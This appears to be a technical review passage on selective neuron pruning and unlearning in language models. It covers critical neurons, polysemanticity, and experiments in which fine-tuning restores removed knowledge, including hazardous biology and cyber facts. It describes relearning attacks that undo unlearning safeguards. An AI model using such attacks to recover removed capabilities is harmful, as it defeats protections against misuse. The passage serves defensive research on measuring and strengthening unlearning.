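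Pochinkov and Schoots did not identify the neurons, but later work makes their suspicion more plausible. Sun and colleagues had found that language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed entries of the residual stream at particular tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) traced these activations to their source by giving models only the token that starts every text. It ranked one layer's feed-forward neurons by their activation on this token, and used the term "massive weights" for the top neurons' rows of W_up and W_gate.

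Zeroing both rows of a neuron sets its activation to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the neuron. Zeroing the rows of the top few neurons in a single layer disrupted the Llama 3 models, even those with 70 and 405 billion parameters. In one example, the model just repeated the user's prompt. When the researchers instead kept those rows and zeroed all the others in the two matrices, the model could still write, though its text differed from the original. The number of neurons needed to cause a collapse depended on the architecture.

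Removing even a single weight can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues call such weights "super weights". *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal test on several models and confirmed that these weights were critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though Qwen's largest weights (1.20) exceeded OLMo-1B's (0.83). A weight's size alone therefore does not identify it as critical. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it may have no super weights, or may have them elsewhere.

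Activation scores can also underrate important parts of a model. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) found that layer normalisation heavily scales down massive activations in a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so a pruning score that multiplies weights by the normalised activations may treat these activations as unimportant. Removing the fine-tuning changes associated with one large entry lowered the model's score from 64.5 to 48.0, while doing the same for two other large entries changed it by no more than two points. This evidence is indirect because the experiment removed changes made by fine-tuning and left the original weights in place.

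It is unclear why a ratio score would select a critical neuron, which should be about equally active on both datasets. One possible reason is a difference in text length. If a neuron has a large, constant activation at the first token of every text and is inactive at all others, its mean absolute activation is inversely proportional to the average text length. Its ratio is then the average length in the retain set divided by that in the forget set. If toxic comments averaged 50 tokens and civil ones 75, the neuron would score 1.5, which might be enough to reach the top 1% when the two sets are as similar as toxic and civil comments. This is speculation, but anyone with the two datasets could check it.

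### How often neurons have several meanings

The risk from shared neurons depends on how many unrelated uses a typical neuron has, and researchers disagree about this. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network because many are polysemantic, a view that most of the field came to hold. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

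If superposition is common, a neuron that responds to code might also be used for any other subject. Pruning it would then cause unpredictable damage, and no retain set of reasonable size could guard against that. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. A network could have no more features than neurons and still represent each feature as a combination of several neurons. In that case, pruning those combinations would work better than pruning individual neurons.

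In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the superposition account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons extending to related subjects during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

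Cammarata acknowledges that the count depends on what qualifies as one job and how weak an activation one includes. At weaker activations, for example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines.

If Cammarata is right, pruning should mostly harm neighbouring subjects, and a researcher could protect them by including plenty of text about them in the retain set. Most of the Mistral results fit this prediction. But deleting a neuron removes both its positive and negative activations, which may serve different functions, and the mean absolute activation combines the two. Scoring them separately would at least reveal neurons where the functions differ.

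Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support Cammarata with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. These results suggest that weak activations add noise to an average like I_abs, and that a score based on the strongest activations might better reflect what a neuron does. They do not mean that one could delete 92% of the neurons, because a different set is active at each token.

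inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The claim that 90% of poles have one main job was still untested.

In the largest Gemma 3 model, about a fifth of the neurons are needed per token on average, so the average neuron is needed at about a fifth of all tokens. Such a neuron could still have just one job if that job is general. For example, a neuron that only detects closing brackets would be useful for code, mathematics and bibliographies. Skills may therefore be hard to separate by pruning even if every neuron has a single purpose.

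*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, one neuron may contribute to unrelated facts at different times. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

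This example shows how a differential score can be misleading for a clean neuron. If the forget set is about hacking and the retain set seldom mentions the Gospels, the neuron may get a high score, and deleting it would weaken an answer about the Bible. The loss might be small, because Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but this redundancy also makes it harder to remove the facts that pruning targets.

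Other recent work is also more favourable to neurons than the older view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in feed-forward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Neither shows that a broad skill such as coding has its own neurons.

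### Safeguards

**Protected neurons.** The simplest protection against a sudden collapse is to exclude critical neurons from the ranking. The method in *House of Cards* can find candidates with little computation, since it needs only the neurons' activations on the opening marker. A researcher could then delete each candidate alone and protect those whose deletion sharply raises perplexity. The finding that deleting such neurons ruins Llama 3 models is good evidence for sparing them, but it doesn't show how much other damage pruning would still do. Sparing general-purpose neurons did help in Deng and colleagues' text-to-image experiments.

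Leaving the first token of each text out of the scores may also help, but only if differences in text length are part of the problem. The formula would then give a neuron that is active only on that token an importance of zero on both sets, so the neuron would never reach the top of the ranking.

**Smaller steps.** The evidence that smaller steps make pruning more selective is weak, since deleting neurons in rounds had little measured benefit in OPT-1.3B. Small steps are mainly useful for revealing a collapse early. If removing 1,760 neurons in one step breaks the model and a single neuron is responsible, restoring half of the remaining candidates at a time would find it in about 11 tests. Steps of 0.5% would have been far too large for Li and colleagues, whose models failed at 0.01%.

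A broader retain set may help a model keep its abilities. Mistral kept most of its abilities when the retain set was the Pile, while the models that Li and colleagues pruned failed with a retain set of mathematics problems. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to the retain set alone. A direct test would repeat the failed experiment with general text added to the mathematics problems. There is better evidence for using larger samples, which made pruning more selective in tests by Pochinkov and Schoots.

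Even tests on a broad retain set can miss damage to a narrow subject. European Parliament proceedings are a small part of the Pile, so accuracy on them could fall by more than half while accuracy on the whole collection stayed high. A stopping rule based on the worst result among many separate subjects would catch this. Having the model write some full answers would catch failures that next-token accuracy misses.

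## Whether pruned knowledge returns after fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a pruned model can also train it further, so pruning offers weak protection if a little fine-tuning can restore what it removed. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that methods like theirs are more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not test this. They suggested measuring how many training steps a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set, and left this for future work because retraining language models is costly.

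### Relearning names after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the most direct experiment in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They used named entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a text and labels them as people, locations, organisations or other names. They trained GPT-2, DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT, with 66 million parameters) on news sentences for three epochs, or passes through the data.

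To find the neurons for location names, they used the probeless ranking of Antverg and Belinkov, which needs no trained classifier (probe). If q_i(c) is neuron i's mean activation on words with label c, its score for that label is

r_i(c) = Σ |q_i(c) − q_i(c′)|, summed over all other labels c′

With only two labels, "location" and "not location", this is the absolute difference between two means. It resembles the difference in means that Li, Sun and Weng used for Neuron Adjust, except that a neuron unusually inactive on place names ranks as high as an unusually active one.

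Lo and colleagues set the weights of the top-ranked half of all neurons to zero and retrained the model on the same task. The table shows F1 scores for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
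|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Pruning removed almost all of DistilBERT's ability to do the task, but the model regained nearly all of it within two epochs of fine-tuning. In one run, its score on location names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then returned to 0.941 after two epochs. Pruning the neurons for people's names gave much the same result.

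In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons did far less harm than pruning random ones, so the ranking can't have identified the neurons most important to the task. One possible reason is that the ranking included almost nothing from the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, whereas random pruning would have removed about half of that layer. The model also had little to relearn. Its score passed the original value within two epochs of retraining and kept rising, which suggests that the original three epochs of training were too few.

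### Where the names were relearned

Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved to earlier layers. Before pruning, 22% of DistilBERT's location neurons were in its last layer, more than in any other. After eight epochs of retraining, that layer had 9%, and layer 4 of 6 had the most, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%. In GPT-2, the location neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

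Part of this shift follows from the pruning itself. So many of the deleted neurons came from DistilBERT's last layer that only about a quarter of that layer's neurons remained for relearning. That would leave layers 4 to 6 with about 31% of the surviving neurons, yet after retraining they contained 45% of the location neurons, so location neurons were still overrepresented in the upper layers. Lo and colleagues say they normalised the figures by the number of unpruned neurons in each layer, but each column adds up to 100%, so it is unclear how much of the effect of pruning they removed.

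Their saliency score has a similar problem. It is a neuron's rank among all neurons, scaled to a maximum of 1, so a surviving neuron's score can rise just because higher-ranked neurons were pruned. The words that activate a neuron are better evidence. One neuron in DistilBERT responded most to surnames such as "Clintons" and "Peterson" before pruning, and to the place names "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague" after two epochs of retraining.

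The second claim is that neurons with related meanings take over. To test it, the researchers compared the average word vector of the five words that most activated a neuron before pruning with that of the five that most activated it after retraining. One neuron in layer 5 had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After retraining, it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so it had become more polysemantic.

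The pattern is less clear across many neurons. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they had learned the concept. In the test with people's names in DistilBERT, the average similarity was 0.56 in layer 1 but only 0.11 in layer 5 and 0.04 in layer 6, the two layers with the highest saliency after retraining. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

### How much the experiment shows

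The recovery took few epochs but many training steps. With 14,987 training sentences in batches of eight, two epochs take about 3,700 updates, and the sentences contain more than 7,000 labelled location names. By comparison, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) found in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* that a model's unlearning of news articles could be reversed after more than 100 steps on a sample of those articles.

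The larger difficulty is that the pruned model was retrained on the whole task. DistilBERT had originally learned the task from the same sentences in only three epochs, so a pruned model that had kept nothing of it might have done nearly as well after two. The experiment lacks a control in which the same neurons are deleted from a copy of DistilBERT that never learned to label names. If that copy had reached 0.915 as quickly, the experiment would show only that half of DistilBERT is enough to learn the task.

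The edit also differs from selective pruning in that it removed half of the neurons, had no retain set, and destroyed the labelling of every kind of name. The neurons were probably not feed-forward neurons either. In DistilBERT, neuron 4148 belongs to layer 5, which fits 768 neurons per layer, the length of the model's residual-stream vectors, rather than 3,072, the number of feed-forward neurons per layer. All three models are small. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover 12 layers, which matches the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters.

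### What training can do to a deleted neuron

For feed-forward neurons, one can work out whether a deleted neuron can come back. Take a neuron with input vector k, bias b and output vector v, and write h = k · z + b for the input to σ and a = σ(h) for the activation. Let d be the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the layer's output at one token. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂v = a · d

∂L/∂k = (d · v) · σ′(h) · z

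∂L/∂b = (d · v) · σ′(h)

Pochinkov and Schoots prune a neuron by setting its input weights k, bias b and output weights v to zero. Its pre-activation h is then zero, and since σ(0) = 0 for both ReLU and GELU, its activation a is zero too, so the gradient to v vanishes. The gradients to k and b also vanish because they contain the factor d · v, where d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Gradient descent therefore leaves k, b and v at zero at every step. Weight decay does too, because it only shrinks weights. Momentum from earlier training could move them, but a new fine-tuning run normally starts without any. Ordinary fine-tuning must then rebuild the removed ability in other neurons.

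The same holds for a deleted attention neuron, whose weights are also all zero. The argument would fail for an activation function such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, because v would then receive a gradient immediately.

Fine-tuning can restore a pruned neuron if only its output vector v was set to zero, as in the relation-erasing experiment by Dai and colleagues. The neuron still responds to the same text as before, so its activation a is nonzero on that text, and v starts to grow again at the first training step that includes it. The table gives the result for each type of neuron, where "input" includes the bias.

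| Weights set to zero | ReLU | GELU | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Stays at zero | Stays at zero | Stays at zero |
| Output only | Can recover | Can recover | Can recover |
| Input only | Stays at zero | Can recover | Stays at zero |

GELU and ReLU differ in the last row because GELU's slope at zero is 0.5, while standard software sets ReLU's slope there to 0. In a gated neuron, the gradient for each input vector has a factor that is zero when the other vector is zero, so fine-tuning can't change either vector when both are zero.

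Dampened weights can recover during fine-tuning because each one still receives a gradient. The gradients are smaller too, which slows recovery under plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser, the usual choice for language models, largely cancels this effect because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. At the learning rate of 0.00002 that Lo and colleagues used, a weight halved from 0.02 to 0.01 could return to 0.02 in about 500 steps if every step increased it.

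Adapters can also break the guarantee. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product B · A, where B normally starts at zero and A at random values. Suppose a researcher adds one to each of the input and output matrices of a GELU layer. At the first step, the remaining neurons produce a gradient for the output adapter's B. B · A then has nonzero entries in every column, including the deleted neuron's, which gives that neuron an output vector again. At the second step, its input weights receive a gradient and the neuron becomes active again. In a ReLU or gated layer, the neuron would stay at zero with these starting values, but others could reactivate it. An adapter can also add new neurons.

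The edit erased the pattern a pruned neuron used to detect, so a revived neuron would start without it. Whatever the model relearns must come either from the new training data or from information still in the remaining weights. The algebra does not determine how much of that information there is.

### Separating recovery from new learning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, measure what the weights still contain after unlearning. They split unrelated facts into two parts, T and V, and apply an unlearning method to both. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since no fact in T helps in guessing a fact in V, correct answers on V must come from the model's weights.

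By their standard, removal is complete when the edited weights contain no information about the answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) should be zero, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method and Y is the answer.

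They applied the test to Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V, and three methods that train the model to forget. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's internal activations on unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The recovery rate is

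accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. Training on T brought back much of the forgotten material even when RMU was applied strongly enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which may mean that those two removed the birthdays completely. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% on V after training on T, so its recovery rate would be about 32% if the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is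 easy to undo. Tests on invented facts, such as those in TOFU, may therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

A control model that was never taught the facts is essential, because fine-tuning on some facts can improve accuracy on others that look unrelated. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions it had not seen improved significantly. Phi-1.5 could not have learned those answers before fine-tuning, so the questions must share patterns that make some answers guessable. Without the control, this improvement would look like recovered knowledge.

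Another design trains the model on material that gives no direct information about the test questions. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) calls this benign relearning and applies it to harmful knowledge, copyrighted text and particular words or phrases. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five samples of other material can hardly have taught the model that much biology.

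When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, recovery tended to take fewer samples if the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. So a model that resists relearning from articles might still recover the knowledge from multiple-choice questions.

The most direct comparison is with a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that such a model's accuracy on the forget set stayed at 50% under relearning, while accuracy recovered in models edited by a wide variety of unlearning methods. The distance between the original and edited weights predicted how well a method resisted relearning, as did whether the model keeps working along a straight path between them. Both would be easy to measure for a pruned model.

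Pochinkov and Schoots mostly studied coding, a skill that can't be tested by splitting the forget set. Deeb and Roger give it as an example of an ability their test can't cover, because practice on one set of programs helps with any other. A better test for a skill would be to fine-tune the pruned model on unrelated data, such as English prose without any code, and see whether its accuracy on code returns. Some of the improvement might only come from repairing general damage, so the same fine-tuning should also be run on a model with random neurons deleted. To test relearning from code itself, one could compare how many examples the pruned model needs with how many a model of the same design needs if it has never seen code.

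### Why trained unlearning reverses

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, argue that training a model to forget often makes some neurons suppress the answer but leaves the neurons that produce it in place. They call the suppressors spurious unlearning neurons. To measure each neuron's contribution, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. The contribution is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against the answer. If unlearning erased knowledge, the positive contributions should shrink. After Llama 3.2 3B was trained to forget facts about celebrities, the negative contributions had grown more than the positive ones had shrunk. The suppressors appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which control how much one token draws on another.

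The researchers then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest, or retrained them on 1,000 general instructions. The table shows Llama's accuracy (%) on the forgotten questions. The original model scored 91.9% on the whole forget set.

| Method | 10% of forgotten questions | 30% of forgotten questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
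| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| KLUE | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats the forget set as answers to avoid. KLUE trains only the neurons that it links to the unwanted knowledge, but this localization alone did not prevent relearning. SSIUU, which Yang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty that stops negative contributions from growing.

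The test includes only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so every method starts at 0%. Recovery should instead be measured from about 33%, because each question has three options and a model that knew nothing would score that much by guessing afresh. After retraining on forgotten questions, the results for gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU and KLUE are clearly above 33%. None of the Llama results after training on general instructions is clearly above it, though Yang and colleagues interpret those as recovered knowledge too. Qwen 2.5 provides better evidence that general instructions can restore knowledge, since gradient ascent reached 63.6% there. Several scores suggest tests of only about 20 questions (68.42% is 13 out of 19), so small differences between methods mean little.

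Pruning adds no weights, so it can't create suppressors. In that respect it is closer to what Yang and colleagues count as erasing. But pruning could still hide a fact if the deleted neuron only helped the model retrieve it from elsewhere. Fine-tuning might then teach the model another way to retrieve it.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied directions in activations instead of single neurons. They applied principal component analysis to the feed-forward activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set. This method finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much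 less of the change along the minor directions.

A simplified model of training explains the difference. If σ_k² is the variance along direction k and T_r is the number of relearning steps, the share of the change that relearning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T_r)

for some constant c. Suppose that ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps reverse only 2.3%, and reaching 90% takes 1,000 steps.

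Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which trains feed-forward outputs to point away from their original directions, and CIR, which removes common directions from the training gradients. They used Deeb and Roger's split, so the table shows accuracy (%) on facts the attacker did not train on.

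| Method | Cyber: unlearned → relearned | Biology: unlearned → relearned | Years: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking without CIR lowered the relearned score on cyber questions only from 55.8% to 52.0%. But the choice of directions mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, the full combination's relearned score was 37.6% rather than 31.6%.

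Fine-tuning may quickly restore what selective pruning removes. Deleting a neuron changes its layer's output only along the neuron's output vector, and the method picks neurons that are very active on the forget set. These neurons probably account for much of the variance in the layer's output on that set, so their output vectors may lie largely along the directions in which the output varies most. If so, the remaining neurons could quickly learn to replace the missing output. One could check this alignment before any retraining by comparing the deleted neurons' output vectors with the principal components of the layer's output.

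### Tests of pruning and similar edits

Some results suggest that removing part of a model's structure can hinder relearning. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) uses projection, which removes the part of an internal vector that lies along chosen directions. Accuracy under most other methods rose from below 40% to more than 45% after one epoch of relearning, and to about 50% after five. With projection, it stayed below 40%, compared with 35% for guessing. Relearning also improved accuracy on retained material, which is a reason to control for general repair.

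*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes selective gradient masking, which steers unwanted knowledge into dedicated parameters during the original training so that developers can later remove those parameters. The method resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike traditional unlearning after training, and little of the knowledge leaked into the other parameters. Deletion can therefore last when the rest of the model contains almost none of the knowledge. Selective pruning has to work with models whose training did not separate the knowledge in this way.

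No one appears to have run a relearning test on selective pruning with separate test facts and a control that was never taught the facts. Lo and colleagues pruned neurons but retrained on the full task. Deeb and Roger, Yang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues used better tests, but on methods that train the model to forget. Shankar and colleagues surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found that none of the method families they reviewed matched a model retrained without the forget set, though they concentrated on gradient-based methods.

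The missing experiment for facts would take fairly little compute, because Deeb and Roger's attack needs only six epochs on 628 questions for each learning rate, in a model with eight billion parameters. Running the attack on a model with selectively pruned neurons, one with the same number of random neurons deleted, and one that never learned the facts would show how much of the forgotten material the remaining neurons still contain.
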